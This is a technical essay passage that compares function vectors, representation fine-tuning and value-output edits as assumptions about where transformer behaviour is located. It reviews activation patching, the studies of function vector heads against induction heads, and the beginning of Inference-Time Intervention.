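# Function vectors, ReFT and value-output writes: three assumptions about where a transformer's behaviour is located

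## How a transformer layer works, and what locating a behaviour means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Interpretability researchers study the computation in between, and some of them edit it. They can make the model answer in French or give antonyms, for example, by changing a value it computes while running. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.

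Designing a method for editing a model means choosing which part of the model to change. That choice rests on a structural prior, an assumption made before seeing any data about which part carries the behaviour. Function vectors assume that the outputs of a few attention heads carry a task. Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, assumes that a behaviour occupies a small subspace of the model's hidden state. The third assumption, a hypothesis common to several studies rather than a single named method, is that when behaviour changes, what attention heads write changes but where they attend does not. Comparing these assumptions requires some knowledge of how a transformer layer works and a clear definition of what it means for a behaviour to be located in part of a model.

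### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each block computes a new vector for each token and adds it to the token's existing vector.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is the hidden state, $h$, and the vector that a component adds is that component's write. At the top of the stack the hidden state is therefore a plain sum:

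$$h^{\text{final}} = \text{token embedding} + \sum \text{attention head writes} + \sum \text{MLP writes}$$

One more matrix then turns $h^{\text{final}}$ into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because this step is also linear, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can split any logit into one term per head and one per MLP. The split treats layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block, as a fixed factor. Being able to split logits this way is a large part of why it seems sensible to ask which component is responsible for an output.

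Adding a vector $v$ to the hidden state at layer 10 changes the input to every later layer, and so changes what those layers write. The final hidden state is still a sum, but it does not simply shift by $v$. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, works through this case and attributes the effect mainly to the non-linear steps in the MLPs and in the normalisation. Experiments show that additive edits often work well, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

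### One attention head, step by step

Attention is the part of the layer that moves information between token positions. A model of width 4,096 might have 32 heads in each layer, and they run in parallel, each adding its own write. At position $i$ a single head does the following:

1. It multiplies the hidden state $h_i$ by a query matrix $W_Q$, and the hidden state $h_j$ at each position up to and including $i$ by a key matrix $W_K$. The dot product of the query with each key, after a rescaling, gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one.
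2. It multiplies each $h_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, which gives a short value vector of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the head dimension.
3. It averages the value vectors, using the attention weights.
4. It multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which turns $m$ numbers back into $d$ numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The last three steps collapse into one expression:

$$\text{write}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j$$

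The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, and their product, the OV matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes for given attention weights. Elhage and colleagues show how cleanly the two circuits separate with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

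The effects of the QK and OV matrices are less separate in a full model than the formula suggests. If training alters only the OV matrices of layer 5, layer 6 receives different hidden states and computes different queries and keys from them. Its attention weights can therefore shift even though no QK matrix has changed. "Where the heads attend stays the same" may thus mean that the QK weights are untouched or, more strictly, that the attention weights are held at their old values.

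The OV matrix also has a limited rank, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. $W_{OV}$ has $d \times d$ entries, but its rank is at most $m$, because it first reduces its input to the $m$ numbers of the value vector and no later multiplication can add independent directions. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) works with heads of 128 dimensions and MLP outputs of 4,096. At those sizes, an OV matrix has almost 17 million entries but a rank of at most 128, so a single head can write only into a subspace with about 3 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions. Ten heads together can reach at most 1,280 dimensions.

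The MLP, which has no such bottleneck, works on each position separately: one matrix expands the hidden state, typically to four times its width, a simple non-linear function acts on each resulting number, and a second matrix projects back down to width $d$. Researchers often describe the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what to add when a pattern is present. None of the three priors singles out the MLP, which is a little odd because a lot of earlier work on editing facts did.

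### Prompts, training and patching

The easiest way to change what a model does is to show it examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a capable model continues with "small". This is called in-context learning (ICL), and it does not change the weights. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that the results depend on phrasing and on the order of the examples.

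Full fine-tuning is further training in which every weight may change. If the original weights are $\Phi_0$, the new ones are $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, and $\Delta\Phi$ is as large as the model itself. For GPT-3 that means 175 billion numbers for each new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller update. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ beside it, so that the layer uses

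$$W_0 + BA$$

where the product $BA$ has a low rank $r$. On GPT-3, whose width is 12,288, a rank of one or two could be enough. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and in one setting, with $r = 4$ on the query and value matrices, the file to store for each task fell from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The query matrix belongs to the QK circuit and the value matrix to the OV circuit, so LoRA in this form can change where heads attend as well as what they write. Its success is no argument for the value-output view in particular.

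Activation patching is a diagnostic technique. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation, such as the output of a single MLP, with its saved value from the Louvre run. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP output carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher then repeats the swap for every other component of interest. A patching result always concerns the difference between two prompts. Here both prompts are in English and both ask for a location, so the swap cannot reveal which parts of the model handle those shared features.

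### Three priors in one notation

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write any edit to the activations as a change to the hidden state:

$$h \;\to\; h + \delta h$$

They also define an ideal edit, the oracle, as $\delta h = h_{\text{FT}} - h_{\text{base}}$, the hidden state of the fine-tuned model minus that of the base model on the same input. It reproduces the fine-tuned model's hidden state exactly. Computing it requires the fine-tuned model, so it is useless in practice, but it is a good reference point. Each structural prior is an assumption that an edit of some restricted form can achieve the same effect as the oracle.

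For function vectors the restricted form is a constant:

$$\delta h = v$$

Here $v$ is the sum of the mean outputs of a few selected heads on prompts that demonstrate the task. The edit adds the same vector whatever the input.

ReFT lets the edit depend on the hidden state, but confines it to a few directions:

$$\delta h = U(Ah + b)$$

$U$ is a trained matrix with only $r$ columns, where $r$ is far smaller than $d$, while $A$ and $b$ determine how far to move along each column. The main version, LoReFT, is a special case of this formula. The method is motivated by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in the hidden state. Ostermann and colleagues point out that steering requires something weaker, namely some sites where additive or low-rank changes have predictable effects. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence for the strong form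 of the hypothesis.

On the value-output view, the change at position $i$ comes through the heads:

$$\delta h_i = \sum_{k} \sum_{j \le i} a^{k}_{ij}\, \Delta W^{k}_{OV}\, h_j$$

The index $k$ runs over the heads, $\Delta W^{k}_{OV}$ is the change in the OV matrix of head $k$, and the attention weights $a^{k}_{ij}$ are those of the base model. Only in this formula does the edit at one token depend directly on the hidden states at other tokens. A ReFT edit at position $i$ uses only $h_i$, so it can use information from earlier in the text only if the base model has already brought that information to position $i$. A function vector does not use any hidden state of the current input.

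The formulas describe a direct change at one layer. Edits at several layers compound, and each passes through the non-linear layers above it.

### Four things that "the behaviour lives here" can mean

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) observes that locating and steering often use the same operation with different aims. A researcher may overwrite an activation to find out what it does, or just to make the model behave as desired. A successful edit does not by itself show that the behaviour is located at the edited activation, because "located" can mean at least four things, which need different tests.

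The weakest claim is that editing the site is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda test it by patching from a clean run, where the behaviour occurs, into a corrupted run, where it does not. Any steering edit that works supports a claim of this kind. Sometimes the claim is trivial. For example, copying the last layer's whole hidden state at the last position from the clean run must reproduce the clean run's prediction, because only the output step comes after it. More generally, a patch at layer 20 carries the effects of the first 19 layers, so the important computation may have happened much earlier.

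A site is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. To test this, researchers patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, or ablate the component by setting its output to zero or to an average. Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. Suppose a behaviour depends on a component C that is active only if A and B both are. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, yet breaking A alone in a clean run destroys the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour and breaking A alone does nothing. Real models contain this either-or redundancy in the form of backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which the backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so ablation showed less than a third of the original effect.

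A third claim is that this site is better than other sites. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, argue that a successful edit does not by itself show whether editing elsewhere in the network could have achieved the same change. The natural check is a matched random control, which applies the same edit, with the same size and budget, at a randomly chosen site or along a random direction. This control can be hard to beat. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case where the best possible edits at random locations did as well as aligning the full model.

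Finally, locating a behaviour may mean finding where training changed the weights. Hidden states are a bad guide to this. Suppose a developer fine-tunes only layer 3 of a 32-layer model. The layer's new writes stay in the residual stream and alter the input of every later layer, so the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models will generally differ from layer 3 onward, although the weights in layers 4 to 32 are identical. An edit at layer 20 might then reproduce the new behaviour very well, even though training never changed that layer. A weight can also change a good deal in training but matter little to the behaviour.

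*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets a sensible standard for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. It also recommends controls that patch unrelated states. Such results would be strong evidence of sufficiency and necessity, and weaker evidence about how the circuit compares with other sites, but they would not show where the weights changed.

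### The recovered fraction

To compare an edit with fine-tuning one needs a common scale. The recovered fraction is the edited model's gain over the base model, divided by the fine-tuned model's gain over the base model:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{FT}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

In an invented example, the base model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly, the fine-tuned model 80 per cent, and the edited model 70 per cent. The edit has recovered 30 of the 40 points that fine-tuning gained, a ratio of 0.75. The ratio is 0 if the edit doesn't change accuracy, negative if it lowers accuracy, and above 1 if the edited model beats the fine-tuned one. Hase and colleagues use a similar ratio for patching, in which 0 means no effect and 1 means the original probability is fully restored.

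Suppose the same edit at a random site reaches 64 per cent, a recovered fraction of 0.6. Only the difference of 0.15 is then evidence for the chosen site. The 0.75 accurately measures how well the edit works, but it greatly overstates the evidence about location.

The ratio is also unreliable when fine-tuning itself gains little, because a small denominator magnifies noise. With a base score of 78 per cent, a fine-tuned score of 80 and an edited score of 79, the recovered fraction is 0.5, but on a test of 200 questions the edited model's gain is only two answers. Equal scores can also hide different behaviour. In the first example, with 100 questions, the fine-tuned and edited models might share as few as 50 correct answers. The choice of score also affects how large an edit's effect appears. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability of an answer by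 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They would also weigh performance against the size of the intervention, and count 80 per cent of performance from 1 per cent of the components as more impressive than 90 per cent from 10 per cent.

No study seems to have scored all three kinds of edit against the same fully fine-tuned model. A score of 0.75 in one paper and 0.9 in another may come from different models, tasks and training budgets, so the gap may have little to do with which assumption is right.

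## Function vectors: the view that a few attention heads carry a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the function vector, the simplest of the three edits, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, a study of in-context learning. When a model reads ten pairs of antonyms and then completes an eleventh, something in its activations must distinguish this task from translation or naming capitals. Todd, Li and colleagues proposed that a small group of attention heads writes a compact representation of the task into the residual stream, and that later layers act on it.

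This proposal combines two assumptions, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. The first is that a constant vector is enough, so the same one works for every query. The second is that a few attention heads supply that vector. Most of the later evidence bears on one assumption or the other, and it supports some versions of the idea more than others.

### Building the vector

Todd and colleagues began with a cruder experiment. They collected prompts that demonstrate a task, recorded the hidden state at the last token in one layer, and averaged it over the prompts. They then added this average to the hidden state of a query that contained a word but no examples. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, adding the average at layer 12 produced the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. The hidden state at that layer therefore contains information about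 the task, but presumably also much that has nothing to do with antonyms.

The rest of the method is a search for the attention heads whose writes matter. It covers only heads because the examples come before the query, and only heads move information between positions.

The search starts with 100 prompts per task, each with ten correct example pairs and a query that the model answers correctly. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the mean output on task $t$ is the head's average write at the last token:

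$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of prompts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one prompt, such as its wording, and keeps what the prompts share. They share a format as well as a task, and the format turns out to matter.

The next ingredient is a set of prompts with shuffled labels. Each example word now has a randomly chosen answer beside it ("hot: short, tall: cold"), so there is no consistent relation to infer, and the probability of the correct answer to the query falls. The researchers run such a prompt again with a single change: they replace the output of one head with its mean output from the correct prompts. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$ is the head's causal indirect effect:

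$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. If the correct antonym has a probability of 0.20 on a shuffled prompt and 0.26 once one head is restored, that head's effect is 0.06. This is activation patching used as a test of sufficiency, except that the patch is an average over many runs rather than an activation from one.

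A head's average indirect effect is its effect averaged over 25 shuffled prompts per task, and then over tasks. For GPT-J, the average covers 18 tasks on which the model, given ten examples, does better than always guessing the most common answer. Because the effect is averaged over tasks, the method selects the same heads for every task. The vectors for two tasks differ only because those heads write different outputs.

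The effects of single heads are small. The largest average indirect effect is about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so no single head comes close to restoring a task. Todd and colleagues therefore take the top-ranked heads as a set $\mathcal{A}$ and add up their mean outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set has 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, about 2 per cent in each. The GPT-J set stops at ten because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about that number, although on some tasks it kept rising as more heads were added. The last step is to add $v_t$ to the hidden state at the final token, about a third of the way up the stack, at layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B.

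### How much of the task comes back

Todd and colleagues averaged their main results over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. They tested the vector on prompts with shuffled labels and on zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples.

| Model and edit | Shuffled labels | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 39.1% | 5.5% |
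| GPT-J + average hidden state of the layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J + function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B), unedited | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX + function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, unedited | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B + function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The zero-shot column is the harder test. A prompt with shuffled labels still shows the format and many words of the right type, which is enough for the unedited GPT-J to score 39.1 per cent. With that much help, even the layer average does well. Without examples, the layer average scores only 9.5 per cent, against 57.5 for the function vector. This gap is the best evidence in the study that the choice of components in the sum matters.

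However, the layer average includes the writes of every earlier component, including MLPs, and also differs in size, so it is not a matched random control. The sum of ten randomly chosen heads would be a closer control. The comparison also varies with the task and the layer, since on antonyms alone the layer average reached 24.3 per cent at layer 12.

On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy averaged 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B, but it varied widely between tasks. In GPT-J, for example, the vectors for synonyms and for sentiment had hardly any effect.

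What these percentages are percentages of matters a great deal for any comparison with fine-tuning. Todd and colleagues scored the vectors only on queries that the model already answered correctly when it had ten examples. In-context learning therefore sets the ceiling, at 100 per cent by construction. A ratio in the style of the recovered fraction would be

$$\frac{57.5 - 5.5}{100 - 5.5} \approx 0.55$$

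for GPT-J, about 0.82 for Llama 2 70B, and 0.04 for the layer average. But the denominator is what ten examples gain over none, and says nothing about what fine-tuning would gain. The filter itself seems harmless, as the effects hardly changed when the researchers dropped it. The ceiling can be low, though. Asked for the capital of the last country in a list, GPT-J with ten examples is right only 32 per cent of the time. A function vector that matched this perfectly would still be a poor substitute for a model fine-tuned on the task, if fine-tuning did much better.

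The vectors also work to some extent outside the format they came from. Across 20 other templates, which varied the labels and punctuation around each pair, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0 per cent with the vector and 6.2 without. In ordinary sentences such as "The word 'x' means", the antonym vector raised the rate of correct antonyms from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent. With the English-French vector, GPT-J sometimes continued in French after translating the word, which the researchers did not want.

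### Ten heads, one insertion layer

The selected heads lie in several layers, but their summed output is added at a single layer. In GPT-J, the ten heads include ones in layers 8, 12 and 24, and the sum is added at layer 9, so the layer-24 head's output arrives fifteen layers early. Todd and colleagues justify summing across layers by pointing out that nearby layers share a vector space. They cite work in which swapping adjacent layers changed little, but layers 9 and 24 are far from adjacent.

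They also ran the more faithful version, in which each head's mean output is added to the residual stream at that head's own layer. On GPT-J it matched the ordinary function vector on most of the six tasks, though it did worse on English to French and better on past tenses. With shuffled labels the two were equal on every task. This answers a good part of the objection, because the same outputs also work at their own layers. But accuracy after insertion can't distinguish the two arrangements, so a vector that works at layer 9 is no evidence that the signal arises there.

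### The vector selects a task that later layers carry out

Adding a constant vector cannot by itself turn every word into its antonym. If adding $v$ to the representation of any word gave the representation of its antonym, then big $+\ v$ = small and small $+\ v$ = big, so $2v = 0$ and the vector would do nothing. Yet the antonym vector works in both directions, so the layers above the insertion point must compute the antonym, and do so differently for each word.

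The effect of depth fits this account. Function vectors work best at early and middle layers, and their effect drops sharply to almost nothing about two-thirds of the way through the network. A vector that directly raised the answers' logits should work just as well near the last layer.

Applying the model's output matrix to the vector for capitals yields Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, all plausible outputs of the task, but applying it to the vector for English to French yields meaningless fragments. Todd and colleagues then constructed substitute vectors that match each original's distribution over its top 100 tokens. The substitute scored 4.8 per cent on antonyms, against 48.2 for the original, and 58.1 on capitals, against 83.2. So for some tasks, a general increase in the probability of the right kind of word explains part of the effect. But the effect also depends on the query. When the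 query is South Africa, the edit raises the log-probability of "Pret", the start of Pretoria, by 4.7 and that of Paris by only 1.0.

So the heads carry information about which task to do, while the ability to do it lies in later components that the method does not cover. The claim that "a few heads carry a task" is therefore much narrower than it sounds. This also suggests that function vectors can trigger abilities the model already has but have no obvious way to add new ones.

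The researchers also tried arithmetic on the vectors. They took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last country in the list. In GPT-J it did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the vector extracted from examples of that task and 32 per cent for ten examples in the prompt. In Llama 2 13B the composed vector worked 37 per cent of the time and the extracted one 73 per cent. Composing a vector for translating the last item failed in every model they tried. These results are too inconsistent to support the idea that each task has a clean, reusable symbol.

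### Models and tasks that need many heads

The original study covered GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and the Llama 2 family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages.

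They also tested task vectors, which Hendel, Geva and Globerson had proposed independently in 2023. A task vector is the whole hidden state at some layer of a prompt with examples, which researchers use to replace the hidden state at the same layer of a zero-shot prompt. The method is a useful comparison because it involves no choice of heads, so it treats a vector as standing for a task without assuming that a few heads supply that vector.

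Da Silva and colleagues used each model's accuracy with five examples as the baseline. For each method, they calculated the share of model-task pairs that reached a given fraction of that baseline at the best layer.

| Method | Half of 5-shot accuracy | Three-quarters | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search over settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
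| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings (at most 16 heads in smaller models and 64 in larger ones, at normal strength), function vectors reached less than half of five-shot accuracy in most cases. The search tried from 2 to 1,024 heads and multiplied the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64. It kept the best score for each pair, which favours the method.

The second row only weakly supports the view that a few heads carry a task, because some of its good scores need many heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so at the top of this range the "function vector" of such a model is the summed output of all its attention. On capitals in Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector did nothing useful until it included 128 heads, more than a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation from English worked poorly with 32 heads or fewer and better with 64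 or 128. Translation into English, past tenses, antonyms and capitals generally worked best with small numbers of heads, although capitals in that Mistral model were an exception.

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind these methods are flawed. I think their data support a narrower conclusion, because four of the 11 tasks are translation out of English, on which function vectors perform worst, and the overall percentages depend on the mix of tasks.

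A small fixed set of heads is enough for some tasks in some models, but nobody can yet predict which. Comparing numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary size, activation functions and other architectural features revealed no pattern that explained the failures.

The original claim is still partly defensible. Todd and colleagues had already reported that some tasks gain from more than ten heads, and they increased the number of heads in proportion to model size. A failed insertion may mean that the heads don't carry the task, or only that adding a constant vector at one layer is a poor way to deliver what they carry. Removing the heads is one way to distinguish these explanations.

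### Function vector heads against induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran that test in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared function vector (FV) heads with induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had argued in 2022 are the main mechanism of in-context learning. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. For example, if "Harry Potter" has occurred once, the head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

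To score heads for induction, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by the same sequence again, and measured how much attention each head paid to the correct earlier token. The FV score is the average indirect effect described above. They then compared the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. The scores are still correlated, and typical FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Similarly, Todd and colleagues had found that three of the ten heads they selected in GPT-J also behaved like induction heads on random text.

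Because of this correlation, removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that act as FV heads, which can confound an ablation study. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top FV heads, and removed FV heads while sparing the top induction heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over all the tasks. They ranked the FV heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so the measured effect was not a result of selecting and testing the heads on the same tasks.

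In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not FV heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads that were not induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy substantially, and more so as models grew. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The comparison with random heads is a proper control, and it is good evidence that FV heads are necessary for in-context learning in a way that most heads are not.

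The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues is largely about what to measure. They defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrinks as models get larger. FV heads are important for doing a task from examples, which is only one of the ways a model uses its context.

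Pythia 2.8B shows why necessity and sufficiency need separate tests. Removing its FV heads lowers few-shot accuracy, as in the other models, but adding their summed mean outputs to a shuffled prompt does not restore it. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the cause is the size of the heads, which have 80 dimensions each where those in similar models have 128. They present this as preliminary, and it rests on very few models. Still, it might explain some of the failures in *Steering off Course* as a problem with the constant vector rather than with the choice of heads.

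In the public checkpoints of the seven Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while FV heads appear at around step 16,000 and strengthen until the end of training. Many of the eventual FV heads start out with high induction scores and then lose them, and the reverse never happens. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism. Removing FV heads that show no induction behaviour does a lot of harm, which counts against the alternative they consider, that these heads do both jobs. However, few-shot accuracy starts to rise along with the induction heads, long before the FV heads emerge. Something else must support in-context learning early in training, so the FV heads are at most the main mechanism of the finished model.

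### The same relation in a different format

If the heads carry the relation "antonym" regardless of format, the vector should be similar whether the examples are open questions or multiple-choice questions. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, using seven relations in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. For the same relation, the function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors for different relations within one type of question were very similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. The similarity between these vectors therefore comes mostly from the format.

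The researchers then looked for heads that represent the relation itself. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs are for every pair of prompts, and correlated these similarities with a table that has a 1 for pairs that share a relation and a 0 for all others. For example, a head scores highly if its outputs on antonym prompts are similar across formats and different from its outputs on other relations. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

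Concept heads and FV heads sit in similar layers but are mostly different heads. In all four models, the top five of each kind had no heads in common, and the top ten shared at most one. The overlap is larger further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 of each kind share 28 heads, where chance would give about ten.

Opiełka and colleagues compared function vectors and concept vectors as edits, using ambiguous prompts that gave three examples of one relation and then two of English-French translation. Given "salty" after such a prompt, Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49 per cent to the start of "salé" and 2 per cent to "sweet". An antonym function vector from English open questions raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French questions instead promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice questions mostly promoted an opening bracket,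 the first character of an answer such as "(b)". The concept vectors raised "sweet" by 49 points when taken from the English open questions, 54 from the French and 35 from the multiple-choice.

The concept vector looks like the better edit on this example, but across tasks its effects are usually smaller when the formats match, and it does almost nothing on a zero-shot prompt. It can strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains but cannot introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads may either detect a relation that FV heads then put into effect or belong to a separate backup circuit. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

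Patching from open questions into multiple-choice ones still identified the same FV heads, which supports the original view's assumption about heads. The results weaken its assumption of a constant vector, since each task would need a separate vector for each kind of format. The earlier success across 20 templates is compatible with this, because those templates were all open questions with different labels and punctuation.

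*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports much better transfer. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, each with eight templates, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 4,032 pairings of a source template with a different target template. For plurals, antonyms and past tenses in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, moving a vector to another template lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The largest loss, on English-to-Spanish translation, was 17.6 points.

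Two features of Nadaf's design limit what his results show. First, he calls his vectors function vectors, but he computes each one as the mean hidden state on prompts with examples minus the mean on prompts without. They come from the whole residual stream, so their success is evidence that a constant vector can work, but not evidence about heads. Second, every template names its task, as in "The opposite of X is" or "What is the antonym of X?", so the vector only has to strengthen an instruction already in the prompt. The bare query used by Todd and colleagues gives no hint of the task. Accuracy with the vector also correlated strongly with accuracy without it (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model), which fits the idea that these edits draw on existing abilities. When the task was to name a word's category, the same procedure scored 8.5 per cent in the base Llama model and 90.2 per cent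 in the base Gemma model.

Nadaf also asked whether steering works only where the answer can already be read from the hidden state. He applied the output matrix to the hidden states at intermediate layers of unsteered runs, a technique known as the logit lens. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the lens did not find the right answer at any intermediate layer. In only three, the lens found the answer but steering failed. A small trained network could extract the answer in five of the ten. Because the lens was applied to runs without the vector, steering without a readable answer is roughly what one would expect if the vector triggers a computation that would not otherwise happen. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, about 20 layers before answers become readable.

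### Selecting heads without patching each one

Causal selection is slow. For GPT-J it means patching 448 heads on 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks, or about 200,000 runs, and Llama 2 70B has more than 11 times as many heads. A gradient offers a shortcut. To first order, the effect of restoring a head is the change in its output multiplied by the sensitivity of the correct answer's probability to that output:

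$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \approx \left(\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde{p})\right) \cdot \nabla_{a_{\ell j}} f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every head. The estimate relies on a linear approximation, which softmax and normalisation can make inaccurate when the change is large.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, take a different approach that doesn't use the correct answer. They average a head's attention from each type of token to each other type over a large corpus. These averages, which they call a mean field, predict what the head would write if it treated every token as it usually does. The difference between the predicted and actual write is the head's mean-field deviation, and a large deviation indicates that the head is responding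 to something specific to the context.

The heads with the largest deviations include many that earlier work linked to in-context learning and some that track position or content. Adler and colleagues report that, after a single forward pass, adding the top heads' deviations to a new prompt transfers a task about as accurately as causal selection does. The deviation also splits into a part due to unusual attention weights and a part due to unusual values, which the average indirect effect cannot separate.

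A criterion that ignores the answer leads to vectors that work about as well as those from causal ranking, which gives some support to the idea that a limited group of heads supplies the task. It gives less support to the idea that causal ranking finds the one right group. The two criteria measure different things, and if partly different heads give similar accuracy, the task information is available from more than one set of heads.

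## Trained offsets on selected attention heads

The function vector method involves no training. LoFiT (2024) and JoLA (2025) also assume that a limited set of heads matters, but they fit the edit by gradient descent. Both developed from an earlier method that computed its vectors without training.

### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA 7B more truthful. They started with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to draw out common misconceptions, and turned it into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran every pair through the model and recorded each attention head's output at the last token. For each head, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from that head's output. Many probes did no better than chance on held-out pairs, but the best reached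 83.3 per cent accuracy.

The method edits the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, the researchers subtract the mean output on false answers from the mean output on true answers, which gives a direction $\theta$. As the model generates each token, they shift the head's output along that direction:

$$z_{\ell i} \;\to\; z_{\ell i} + \alpha\,\sigma_{\ell i}\,\theta_{\ell i}$$

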